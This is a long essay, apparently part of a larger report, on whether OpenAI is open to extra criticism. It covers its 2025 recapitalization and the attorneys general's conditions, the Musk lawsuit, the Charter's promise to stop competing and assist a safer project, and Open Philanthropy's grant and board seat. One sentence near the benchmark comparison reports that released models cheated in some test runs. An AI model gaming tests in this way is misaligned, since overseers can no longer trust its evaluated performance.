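This letter also contains the most direct argument for judging OpenAI differently. In a footnote, the signatories accept that a commercial company could in principle build AGI responsibly. But they argue that OpenAI "committed to holding itself to a higher standard" in its articles and public statements, repeatedly benefited from its charitable structure, and shouldn't be allowed to discard that structure under the pressure it was meant to withstand.

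The signatories infer a higher standard from the purpose stated in the articles. That is reasonable, since directors who must put the public first have less freedom than directors who may put shareholders first. But the standard applies to how directors use a charity's assets and powers, so it wouldn't make a faulty chatbot from OpenAI worse than an equally faulty one from Google.

The signatories didn't dismiss the need for capital, and they accepted that OpenAI's structure put it at a competitive disadvantage, but they said this was by design. They also pointed out that investors seemed to dislike the profit caps, and that OpenAI had never explained why addressing that concern also required ending the nonprofit's control.

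OpenAI soon gave them some support on this point when it announced on May 5 that the nonprofit would stay in control, though the caps would still be removed. If the company could raise money with the nonprofit in charge, the need for capital was never a sufficient reason to remove the nonprofit from control. But OpenAI conceded nothing about the law. In a letter to Bonta ten days later, OpenAI (2025) maintained that it "is and will remain fully compliant" with its legal obligations and that many of the arguments in a petition against it would fail once the facts were fairly stated.

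### Why control might mean little

Hedley and four others, including the law professor Michael Dorff, welcomed the reversal but doubted it was enough. In a follow-up letter of May 12, Not For Private Gain (2025) argued that a nonprofit could formally control a public benefit corporation without being able to make it put the mission first.

Suppose the nonprofit elects a director because she cares about the mission. Once she is on the corporation's board, Delaware law requires her to balance the mission against shareholders' financial interests, whoever elected her. If she decides that profit should win in a particular case, the nonprofit can perhaps fire her, but her replacement will have the same legal duty and may reach the same decision. The attorneys general can't do much about it either, because they supervise the nonprofit's directors, who have no power to make the corporation's board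 put the mission first.

Shareholders with a significant stake could still sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its public benefit, but the letter writers knew of no reported case in the decade or more since Delaware passed the law. The corporation therefore has a duty to the public in theory, but only these shareholders can enforce it, and most of them would bear the cost.

### What the attorneys general obtained

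Bonta signed the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI on October 27, 2025. Jennings announced a "Statement of No Objection" the next day. Her office had reviewed the transaction for more than a year and hired its own lawyers and financial adviser, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office would not go to court to oppose the plan and had secured concessions on safety and the use of charitable assets.

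There were 20 concessions, by the count in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). That document compares the result with both the old structure and the December 2024 plan, and the main differences are these:

| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the business | Nonprofit manages it | Corporation's own board | Corporation's own board, whose directors the nonprofit appoints and can remove |
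| Mission or profit | Mission first | Directors balance the two | Mission alone on safety and security, balance elsewhere |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2 percent, plus all profits above the caps | Roughly 9 to 19 percent, going by press reports | 26 percent, plus a warrant for more shares |
| AGI, once built | Nonprofit governs it | No special right | No special right beyond its safety powers |

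The most important condition bars the corporation's directors from considering shareholders' financial interests when they decide a safety or security issue. This at least partly addresses the problem of the well-meaning director. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, also keeps a Safety and Security Committee that can halt a model's release even if the applicable risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair can't sit on the corporation's board.

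Other conditions let the two states monitor OpenAI. Senior executives must be available to meet with the offices of the attorneys general at least quarterly, and OpenAI must give 21 days' notice of any transaction that would narrow the nonprofit's rights. According to *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*, the decision not to object depends on OpenAI meeting the conditions, and both offices kept the option of going to court.

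Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board's brief removal of Altman in 2023 is a weak counterexample, since the reason the directors gave was his lack of candor.

The letter writers also worried that the same people were mostly supervising themselves, since all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the corporation's board. The attorneys general required a second director who did not sit on the corporation's board within a year, and annual training on the directors' duties. Training is a rather weak remedy for people who owe one duty to the public and another to shareholders. Shareholders can also remove the corporation's directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in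 any twelve months.

Whether the public gained or lost money is unclear because OpenAI hasn't published the details of the old profit caps. Twenty-six percent of the company was worth about $130 billion in October 2025, which implies a value of about $500 billion for the whole. The old arrangement gave the nonprofit a much smaller share of modest success and a much larger share of enormous success. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the caps allowed investors and employees $1 trillion in total:

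- If the company is eventually worth $800 billion, a 2 percent stake gives the nonprofit $16 billion, while a 26 percent stake gives it $208 billion.
- If it is worth $10 trillion, the old rules give the nonprofit about $9 trillion, while a 26 percent stake gives it $2.6 trillion plus whatever the warrant adds.

OpenAI's leaders had designed the caps for an outcome in which AGI produces almost unimaginable wealth. The warrant restores some of that gain, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much. It pays out only if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The letter writers feared that this condition could tempt the Foundation to favor speed over caution. The Foundation's stake has since fallen to about 22.5 percent.

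Hedley and the three others who signed the November statement thought the restructuring "plainly does not advance" the charitable mission but was a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan. They regretted that the mission didn't have to come first in areas such as lobbying, and called the loss of nonprofit governance over AGI "poignant". They were among the people most committed to stopping the original plan, so their approval of the safety conditions carries some weight, although they were partly assessing the results of their own campaign.

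### The missing word "safely"

The nonprofit also states its mission in its annual tax filings, and the version for 2024 no longer contains the word "safely". This is the loss of safety language that Gioino reported. The change looks bad, particularly in the year when OpenAI proposed to separate its charity from its business.

Deleting "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing probably changed little about OpenAI's legal duties, and is better evidence of what OpenAI wanted to emphasize. The purpose clause in the 2020 articles didn't contain the word either, so the earlier tax filings had described the mission more cautiously than the articles did. The contract for the capped-profit company did refer to "safe artificial general intelligence", but OpenAI gave up that contract in the recapitalization. However, the new corporation's certificate of incorporation requires directors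 to consider only the mission in safety decisions, which protects the public more than the word in the tax filings did.

### Musk v. Altman

Musk's lawsuit could have tested the charitable duty in court. He alleged a breach of charitable trust, which he said Microsoft had aided with its $10 billion investment in 2023. He also alleged that Altman and Brockman had unjustly enriched themselves. He asked the court to remove Altman from the board and end OpenAI's for-profit status, and in April 2026 he asked for any damages to go to OpenAI's charity.

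The case ended on the first question on the verdict form, whether Musk had sued before the deadline, which the jurors answered in less than two hours. Musk filed the case in August 2024 and the limit for the charitable trust claim was three years, so the dispute was largely about what had happened before August 2021 and what he knew about it. OpenAI argued that he had stopped donating directly in 2017 and that the for-profit company had existed since 2019. Musk replied that the breach wasn't complete, or at least that he didn't know of it, until Microsoft's investment removed the profit caps.

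Both sides then overstated the result. William Savitt, who led OpenAI's defense, told reporters that the decision was substantive and that OpenAI was a "not-for-profit, mission-driven organization", the Daily Journal reported. He had a point that the decision was substantive. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had twice declined to end the case over the deadline because the timing depended on disputed facts, and the jurors resolved that dispute against Musk. She later said that a "substantial amount of evidence" supported their finding, according to the Washington Examiner. But the jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had kept to its mission.

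Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, thought he would have won if the jury had reached the charitable trust claim, though nobody knows which side the jurors would have believed. His evidence included a journal in which Brockman wrote that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out. Altman and Brockman testified that Musk had demanded control of the company and stopped funding it when they refused, and their lawyers argued that his donations came without conditions (The Decoder, 2026).

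The jury's finding that Musk, a donor, sued too late sets little precedent, and it doesn't stop an attorney general from enforcing OpenAI's charitable purpose. Musk complained of a "calendar technicality" in a statement quoted by The American Bazaar and said that letting it stand would create a precedent for looting charities. By early December 2026, no ruling on his promised appeal had been reported, so the verdict stood.

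### A duty most competitors didn't owe

Most of the comparison developers started as businesses or inside one, so their directors never had to answer to an attorney general for a charitable purpose. OpenAI's directors did, which gives critics a solid reason to make an additional charge against it. A competitor that reorganized to suit its investors would have been making a business decision, but OpenAI's December 2024 proposal to do the same would have taken control of its business away from a charity that had accepted $130.5 million in donations.

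OpenAI never carried out that proposal, though people sometimes blame it as if it had. It changed its plan after the attorneys general and many others objected. Critics can fairly hold the attempt against its leaders as evidence of what they would have done with less supervision, but an attempt the law prevented is less serious than a completed breach.

The October 2025 agreement also limits what critics can now claim. The attorneys general of Delaware and California enforce OpenAI's duty to the public, and if anyone can release OpenAI from that duty, they can. They agreed not to oppose a structure in which the mission comes first only on safety and security. When the corporation's directors decide on prices or lobbying, they may now weigh shareholders' interests much as directors elsewhere do. Critics can still cite the Charter to argue that directors must put humanity first in those decisions,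 but they can no longer say that Delaware and California require it. The agreement doesn't mean the attorneys general thought the arrangement was good, since they may have wanted to avoid a long and uncertain case. It also doesn't settle what Altman owes to early recruits.

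## The Charter's promise to stop competing and assist a safer project

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before we do", it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". Companies almost never promise to give up and help a competitor win. OpenAI explained that it feared late-stage AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It would settle the details in "case-by-case agreements", and it suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

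The promise could slow a race even if OpenAI never had to keep it, but only if competitors believed it. Suppose a careful laboratory is a few months ahead of OpenAI and would like to spend those months testing its model. It will probably skip some of the tests if it expects OpenAI to overtake it, but it can take the time to run them if it expects OpenAI to stop competing and help.

### Reading the clause phrase by phrase

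OpenAI did not name anyone to judge whether a project qualifies, so OpenAI decides by default. This matters more for some phrases in the promise than for others.

A project can be very safe without being "value-aligned". If an army built a perfectly obedient AGI for one government, OpenAI would have no duty to help, because elsewhere in the Charter it promised to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power". To judge whether a project is value-aligned, OpenAI would have to look at who controls it and who would benefit from it. But a company that has to judge a competitor's values can easily conclude that they differ from its own. Desmarais (2026) reports in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* that Anthropic refused to give the US government unrestricted military access to its AI in February 2026, and that OpenAI signed its own deal with the Department of War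 at the end of that month. Each company could sincerely believe that the other didn't share its values.

A project is "safety-conscious" if its people take the danger seriously, even if they haven't solved alignment. Outsiders can look at how much it spends on safety research and whether it has ever held back a model because of a bad test result. Almost every frontier developer qualifies on a very generous reading of the phrase, but none does on a very demanding one, since Soares thought in 2022 that no leading developer came close to meeting his institute's conditions.

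The clause also doesn't require the other project to be safer than OpenAI, though people often describe it that way. OpenAI could be the more careful of the two and still have to stop competing, because it was worried about the race itself. Being at least as careful as the other project is therefore a weaker defense for OpenAI than it sounds.

Outsiders can't easily judge whether a project "comes close," because the best evidence is internal. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic let METR see internal data for this work but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. OpenAI, as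 one of those developers, would have to decide whether Anthropic was close without seeing that evidence.

OpenAI and Anthropic could get a better view of each other's AI by testing it. They nearly agreed to do so, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. Ehsan (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the deal collapsed after reaching the contracts stage.

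The phrase "before we do" is the hardest part of the promise to apply. It could mean that the other project gets close to AGI when OpenAI isn't close, or that it looks likely to finish first. Both readings require one project to be ahead. If two companies are level, each can say that the other isn't ahead, and the promise doesn't clearly apply. Yet OpenAI said that a close race was what it feared. The Charter made such a race more likely in one respect, because it also said that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities". An employee who took both commitments seriously would try hard to keep OpenAI ahead, then stop competing if it fell behind.

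The Charter's "case-by-case agreements" would need another developer's consent and may raise legal problems. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned that antitrust law might prevent AI companies from agreeing to a coordinated pause. An agreement under the Charter would go further, since OpenAI would stop competing with another developer and help it build AGI. In September 2026 four consumers sued OpenAI, Anthropic and two competitors, alleging that they had illegally agreed to slow the improvement of their products. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and doesn't allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

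This excuse is weak for OpenAI, though. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, reported that days before the lawsuit Altman had said OpenAI didn't intend to wait for an antitrust exemption, and that its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said it had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. OpenAI could also stop on its own, because the law covers agreements between competitors.

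The example trigger is the most precise part of the clause, but OpenAI wrote only that a typical condition "might be" a better-than-even chance. It didn't say whose estimate would count, so an executive who doesn't want to stop can put the chance at 45 percent and keep competing.

Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, its directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests when they decide a safety or security issue. They could therefore consider the enormous cost to investors of helping a careful competitor only if that decision were an ordinary question of strategy rather than a safety issue.

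### Microsoft's power to block mergers

Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, led OpenAI's safety team and helped draft the Charter, according to *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of Farrow and Marantz's article. In 2019, while OpenAI was negotiating an investment from Microsoft, he gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands. The first was to keep this clause, and Altman agreed to it.

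In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei discovered that someone had added a provision giving Microsoft the power to block any OpenAI merger. According to the article thezvi quotes, Amodei confronted Altman, who denied that the provision existed. Amodei then read it aloud and eventually made another colleague confirm to Altman that it was there. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," Amodei recalled. Altman says he doesn't remember the dispute.

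Amodei left the next year and founded what became one of OpenAI's main competitors, so he isn't a neutral witness to Altman's behavior. But the more important part of his story is about the terms of a contract that other people have also seen. Altman's failure to remember an argument doesn't contradict Amodei's account of those terms.

It is less clear whether the provision betrayed the clause. Farrow and Marantz call it the "merge-and-assist" clause, but the Charter doesn't mention merging. OpenAI could have stopped training frontier models, or lent its researchers to another laboratory, without merging with anyone. On that reading, Microsoft could block only one way of keeping the promise, so "eighty per cent" is too high.

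Still, Amodei helped write the clause and presumably knew what its drafters meant. If they took assistance to mean joining forces with the other project, Microsoft could now block what they most expected to do. The provision also made the promise less believable, since a careful competitor would have to wonder whether OpenAI was still free to keep it.

### A safeguard in print

OpenAI was still citing the clause in 2023. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a post from that year, it wrote that it had tried to set up its structure in a way that "aligns our incentives with a good outcome", and gave as examples the clause, the cap on investors' returns and the nonprofit's control of the company. OpenAI also promised in the post to operate as if the risks of AGI were existential.

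The clause doesn't quite belong in that list. The cap limited what investors could earn and the nonprofit could overrule the business, so both had an immediate effect. The clause would change nothing until OpenAI's own leaders decided that its conditions had been met. OpenAI's post also left out those conditions, loosely paraphrasing the clause as one about "assisting other organizations to advance safety instead of racing with them", so readers could easily have taken it for a general policy of cooperation.

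If Amodei's account is right and Microsoft still had its veto in 2023, OpenAI was reassuring the public with a safeguard that its largest partner could partly block. That is a more serious complaint than the Charter's vague wording in 2018, when OpenAI had no such partner. It also supports the premise that OpenAI gained from its promise, at least in goodwill.

Later that year OpenAI's board came close to doing what Amodei had wanted to protect. A few days after the board removed Altman, Reuters reported that it had approached Amodei about replacing Altman and merging the two companies. Amodei declined both proposals, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *奥特曼曝出SI三大终局* (2026).

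There's no good evidence that the directors thought they were applying the clause. They had just lost their chief executive and were in danger of losing most of their staff, which is reason enough to look for a merger. But the episode shows a weakness in the promise, because OpenAI can't assist a project that doesn't want its help. Amodei had left partly because he disagreed with OpenAI about how to build AI safely. OpenAI could still have stopped competing with him without his consent.

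### The new principles of April 2026

In *Our principles*, Altman lists democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability as principles, but doesn't mention the clause or the Charter. The closest passage is under resilience, where he expects "periods where we need to collaborate with governments, international agencies, and other AGI efforts" until serious alignment, safety or societal problems are sufficiently solved.

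Altman's 2026 passage is broader than the Charter's clause in some ways, since OpenAI might have to hold back its own work even if it were well ahead of everyone else, and the collaboration could include governments. But Altman wrote "we expect", where OpenAI had written "we commit" in 2018, and an expectation can turn out to be mistaken without anyone breaking their word. He also gives no example of a trigger, and nothing in the passage suggests that OpenAI would be the one to give way.

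Under adaptability, Altman notes how much more influential OpenAI has become and promises to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* reads this section as reserving the right to change course. OpenAI is entitled to change its principles, and it's better to admit that openly. But the post leaves out the best-known promise in the old principles without explaining why, so it falls short of the openness Altman promises in it. Criticizing the omission is fair by his own account, since he closes by writing that it is "very fair to critique us on every decision".

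Many reports went further. Desmarais wrote that OpenAI would no longer step aside, and ChatAI's *OpenAI Rewrites Its Founding Principles for the First Time in Eight Years* called the change a deletion. These claims were premature, because OpenAI's website still carried the 2018 Charter, including the clause, on August 16, almost four months later. OpenAI had published a second set of principles without withdrawing the first or explaining how the two fit together.

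The clause may have lost more force in October 2025 than in April 2026, because the October recapitalization ended the contract that put the Charter ahead of investors' returns.

Altman had a respectable argument for dropping the clause, but he would have had to make it openly. If OpenAI gave its people and computers to whichever careful project was ahead, a single organization might end up controlling AGI, and his first principle is to resist such concentration. OpenAI had already argued in 2025 that its profit caps suited a world with one dominant AGI effort, and the same could be said of the clause.

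His reported remarks to staff in October 2026 give a better idea of where he stands. According to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, he described three proposals that people in the industry had discussed. The first was an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The second was for the main laboratories to merge or do their research through a single organization. In the third, which Altman called terrible, one company gets so far ahead that it can "melt everyone else's GPUs", meaning the chips its competitors depend on.

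The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026) reports that he also told them OpenAI couldn't let itself lose ground to competitors. The account is secondhand, and a remark at a staff meeting isn't company policy, but the remark is hard to reconcile with a promise to stop competing. The merger proposal is closer to the spirit of the clause, except that every company would give up its independence at once, whereas in 2018 OpenAI had offered to act first and alone.

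### Has anyone met the conditions?

In June 2025 Altman wrote on his blog that "the takeoff has started", and Farrow and Marantz suggested that this was arguably the moment when, under the Charter, OpenAI might stop competing. I think that's too quick. Altman was saying that AI much smarter than people was on its way, but he didn't say that another project was closer to it than OpenAI.

The case was stronger by late 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The Charter's definition of AGI is easier to satisfy, because it requires AI to outperform humans only at most economically valuable work. The example trigger also allows two years, which from December 2026 means until the end of 2028. Anyone who accepts the middle of the group's range should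 therefore think it more likely than not that somebody will build AGI by then. One objection is that a lot of valuable work is physical and robots may take longer. The group's forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI progress much.

But the forecast is about the whole field, while the clause is about one project. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 70 percent chance that OpenAI or Anthropic builds AGI by the end of 2028:

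- Anthropic gets there first in 40 of those 70 points, and OpenAI in the other 30.
- In 20 of OpenAI's 30 points, Anthropic follows before the deadline.
- Anthropic's chance of succeeding by the deadline is then 60 percent, but its chance of doing so before OpenAI is only 40 percent.

With these numbers, the example trigger is met if "success" means building AGI at all, but not if the project also has to beat OpenAI, as the words "before we do" suggest. People who agree on every probability could therefore still disagree about whether OpenAI has to stop.

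Anthropic is the obvious candidate for the safer project. Feedbagel's *OpenAI's Charter Commitment to Surrender AGI Race to Safety-Focused Competitors* summarizes one commentator's argument that OpenAI should surrender the race to Anthropic, because its safety-focused culture and its method of training models on written principles make it the project the Charter describes. Its chief executive's public statements also fit that description. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for developers to slow the rate at which they improve their models so that work on the risks could keep up.

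Statements like this do little to distinguish the two companies. Altman supported the essay, and in July OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had joined Amodei and more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories in asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one was needed, Fortune (2026) reported. Both companies were also still competing hard. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, blamed the deep split between them for a race-like push towards more powerful models. A company in that position is at best an awkward example of the project described in the Charter.

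I would still call Anthropic safety-conscious in the ordinary sense. It publishes a good deal about the risks of its models and lets outsiders examine some of its internal data. The clause required no more seriousness about safety than that. It is much more doubtful that Anthropic is ahead.

Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first in November 2026. Two of Mowshowitz's posts that month, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reported scores on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test. With the standard setup, Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent, but Astra scored 100 percent with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. OpenAI did better on one measure of safety. *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), from the security startup Gray Swan, found that Astra cheated in 0.8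 percent of test runs and Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent.

These tests cover released models, and both companies have stronger unreleased ones. A difference of a few points on a benchmark is also weak evidence of who will build AGI first. At most it suggests that the two companies are close, which is when the clause is least useful as a guide.

Nobody has the job of settling the matter. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have been trying to set up a standards body for frontier AI by the end of 2026 or early 2027, but they disagree about whether it should test models itself or leave that to others, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径* (2026). Amodei has argued for binding regulation like the Federal Aviation Administration's, with technical testing of frontier models. Either body might produce evidence about how safe a project is, but it would need a different mandate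 to decide that one company had beaten another.

OpenAI's defenders can fairly say that it never broke the clause because the clause was never triggered, and the evidence doesn't prove them wrong. But this defense is suspiciously convenient when OpenAI itself decides whether the condition has been met, and a conditional promise usually includes some duty to check the condition. Someone who promises to meet a friend's train if it arrives after midnight isn't excused from going because they refused to check the timetable. The Charter sets out no procedure for checking, and neither *Planning for AGI and beyond* nor the 2026 principles contains an assessment of whether any competitor qualified.

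### Broken, blocked or quietly dropped

Critics tend to say that OpenAI broke this promise, but they could mean any of several things. Suppose Maria promises an elderly neighbor that she'll drive him to the hospital if his heart trouble returns. If it returns and she stays at home, she has broken her promise. If she sells her car while he is well, she hasn't broken it yet, but she has made it much harder to keep and ought to tell him. If she keeps the car but privately decides not to go, while her note offering a lift is still on his fridge, she wrongs him by letting him go on counting on her when he might have asked someone else.

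The evidence doesn't show that OpenAI broke the promise in the first way. A critic would need to show that a project with the right values and a serious attitude to safety had come close to AGI before OpenAI did. As of December 2026, it is still unproven that any such project has done so.

By Amodei's account, the Microsoft provision gave Microsoft a veto over the most complete form of assistance but left OpenAI free to stop competing. That would have made the promise less credible and harder to keep, though not impossible. If his account is accurate, this is a real fault, even if no project ever met the Charter's condition for stopping and assisting.

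The best-supported complaint is that OpenAI has let the promise lapse without saying so. It published new principles that leave the clause out, yet the old promise was still on its website months later. Its chief executive also reportedly told staff that the company couldn't risk losing ground. Some of this could be carelessness, but the company had promised to be open about this kind of change, and nobody with the right to release it from the old promise had done so.

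It's unclear how much harm this did. Amodei had more reason than anyone to rely on the clause, but he seems to have stopped believing in it in 2019. It's hard to imagine Anthropic planning its safety tests in 2026 on the assumption that OpenAI would stop and help. Employees who joined because of the Charter, and readers whom OpenAI reassured with the clause in 2023, have a stronger case that they were misled.

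The clause therefore supports a further criticism of OpenAI, mostly about its candor. It does not justify treating OpenAI as if it had refused to stop when the Charter required it to. OpenAI could answer much of the criticism by saying plainly whether the clause still binds it and, if so, who would decide that another project had met the conditions.

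## Open Philanthropy's grant and board seat: trust borrowed from others

People who found the Charter reassuring were relying on OpenAI's own account of its intentions. Many people who worried about AI risk could also rely on the judgment of Open Philanthropy, which had given OpenAI $30 million and sent Karnofsky, its executive director, to join OpenAI's board.

Inherited trust is the trust a developer gains when people or organizations that are already trusted fund it, join its board, work for it or speak well of it. A developer can gain it without promising anything. In that case, critics can't say the developer broke its word, so they have to explain what else it owed, and to whom.

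Suppose a respected doctor tells her patients that a new clinic is careful, and many of them go there for operations. The clinic has promised them nothing, but it knows why they came. If it hides a run of infections from the doctor, it wrongs both her, because she is risking her reputation, and the patients who count on her to warn them. It owes the doctor the facts she needs to decide whether to keep recommending it, though it doesn't owe the patients better surgery than other clinics offer. If the trust OpenAI inherited created any duty, it was probably a duty of candor like this one.

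### What Open Philanthropy wanted for its money

OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy (2017) proposed going further, with a partnership between the two organizations and $10 million a year for three years, which OpenAI could spend as it liked. Karnofsky and one other director would jointly oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week, and expected to argue for alignment research, careful analysis of future AI policy and good basic research.

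Open Philanthropy thought that funding OpenAI was probably useful in itself, but wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". It wanted to get close to organizations that employed top researchers, were advancing the field and were trying to build AI powerful enough to transform society. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fit best. It reasoned that if such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than any group that only studied the risks, and a board seat would give Open Philanthropy some say early on.

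Open Philanthropy endorsed OpenAI with reservations. It had disagreed with how OpenAI described the risks at its launch, especially the emphasis on distributing AI widely, because keeping some breakthroughs secret might turn out to be safer. By 2017 it knew of no clear disagreements, though it wouldn't be surprised if new ones arose. It wrote that OpenAI's leaders appeared "highly value-aligned with us", and readers probably remembered this better than the reservations. OpenAI's staff reviewed the text before publication, so the company knew how its new funder was describing it.

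Open Philanthropy also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers at the time, were its technical advisors and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Some overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, and Open Philanthropy deserves credit for disclosing it. But it had picked out OpenAI and DeepMind largely on the views of its technical advisors, at least two of whom worked at OpenAI. Someone who heard good things about the company from Karnofsky, Amodei and Christiano might have mistaken closely linked opinions for three independent ones.

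Open Philanthropy planned to check all this later, through informal reviews every year and a more thorough one after three years, before deciding whether to renew the grant. It would ask whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did, whether OpenAI was still among the leading groups, and how far the two organizations agreed about the risks. When considering renewal, it wanted to know whether OpenAI seemed to be a significant positive force for reducing those risks, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was helping it become one.

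Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have published any review. The three years ended in 2020, and in April 2024 the grant page still had no follow-up. It may well have done the reviews privately, and it never promised to publish them. But people who were reassured by its judgment in 2017 didn't find out whether it had changed its mind.

### The vote in 2019

Two years after the grant, Karnofsky had to vote on the capped-profit company. According to Farrow and Marantz, as quoted by thezvi, he objected that the plan severely undervalued the nonprofit and said, "I can't do that in good faith." Notes from the time record that he voted no. A lawyer for the board then said his dissent "might be a flag to investigate further" whether the new structure was legitimate, and the minutes record an abstention, apparently without his consent. OpenAI replied that several employees remember him abstaining,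 and it gave the reporters the minutes.

The minutes can't settle this, because someone allegedly entered the wrong vote in them. If the notes are right, that was serious misconduct, as it would have been at any company. But even by OpenAI's account, Karnofsky did not vote for the plan, though he had joined the board specifically to help oversee governance and this was the biggest change to it. People who trusted OpenAI partly because of him had no way of knowing that when the company announced the new structure in March 2019.

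It's hard to say who should have told them. Boards normally keep their discussions confidential, and OpenAI had no general duty to publish how each director voted. Karnofsky could have resigned, but he stayed for about two more years, perhaps because he thought he could do more good on the board. Outsiders could easily read his staying as approval. A director who vouches for a company often learns things he can't pass on, so the people relying on him may learn of his doubts only after everyone else.

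### Toner takes the seat

The Amodeis left OpenAI in 2020 and founded Anthropic with other former colleagues. Karnofsky, by then Daniela Amodei's husband, left the board in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest. He invited Helen Toner to replace him, according to her biography on doc.surf. She had worked at Open Philanthropy and was director of strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank that Georgetown University had set up with $55 million from Open Philanthropy.

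She had close ties to the funder but didn't represent it. Open Philanthropy hadn't mentioned any right to name a successor when it announced the grant, and its three years of funding were over. People who later said it had "lost its seat" assumed an arrangement that may never have existed.

When OpenAI announced Helen Toner's appointment to its board, it mentioned her time at Open Philanthropy, and Altman praised her "emphasis on safety, which is critical for our efforts and mission" (OpenAI, 2021). Open Philanthropy had done most of the vouching in 2017, but now OpenAI itself was using a director's reputation to reassure people. That gave it less excuse if it later found her interest in safety inconvenient.

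According to OODA Loop, which cites earlier Bloomberg reporting, Toner co-wrote a research paper that contained some criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and Altman tried to have her removed from the board.

Another director, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, had joined in November 2018 and later testified that she had felt "cautiously optimistic" at the time (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Farrow and Marantz write that as she left a meeting, an employee took her aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT there without a required safety review. Altman had briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it.

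### The firing and its lesson

The board shrank from nine members shortly before Karnofsky left to six by November 2023. Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and D'Angelo voted to remove Altman, and they probably couldn't have done it without Toner's vote. In that sense the relationship that began with the grant eventually brought real power, though only for a few days. More than 90 percent of the staff threatened to quit, which brought Altman back and forced three of the four off the board, as IMD noted.

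When she resigned, Toner (2023) denied the common assumption that safety-minded directors had tried to slow OpenAI down. She wrote that the decision had been about "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company". If she's right, the directors couldn't do their job because they couldn't rely on what the chief executive told them, which is very like the doctor's complaint about the clinic.

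In May 2024 Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist that AI companies can't be trusted to govern themselves and that governments must regulate them, Business Insider reported. They stood by firing Altman, blaming "long-standing patterns of behavior exhibited by Mr Altman" that they said had "undermined the board's oversight of key decisions and internal safety protocols" (quoted in Editor & Publisher). Self-governance failed at OpenAI even though its board had a charitable purpose and the formal power to fire the chief executive, so companies with weaker safeguards would presumably do worse.

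A better organized board might have won. This one gave the public a single vague reason for the firing and seems to have been unprepared for the staff's reaction. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the firing, also rejected the former directors' account and pointed to an external review that they had commissioned. But that review is a weak answer to a complaint about candor, because OpenAI never released a report of it. Many current and former employees told Farrow and Marantz that they were shocked by how little the company disclosed.

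Mira Murati, who had no part in Open Philanthropy's grant, later gave evidence that supports the directors. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury* that she testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the company's internal safety board, and that she did not believe he was telling the truth. Although she now runs a competing company, she said this under oath.

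### Would OpenAI have managed without the grant?

OpenAI was more than a year old when Open Philanthropy announced the grant, so it didn't need the money to get started. People still disagree about whether the grant made OpenAI grow faster. If Open Philanthropy paid the full $30 million, it supplied about 23 percent of the donations OpenAI raised.

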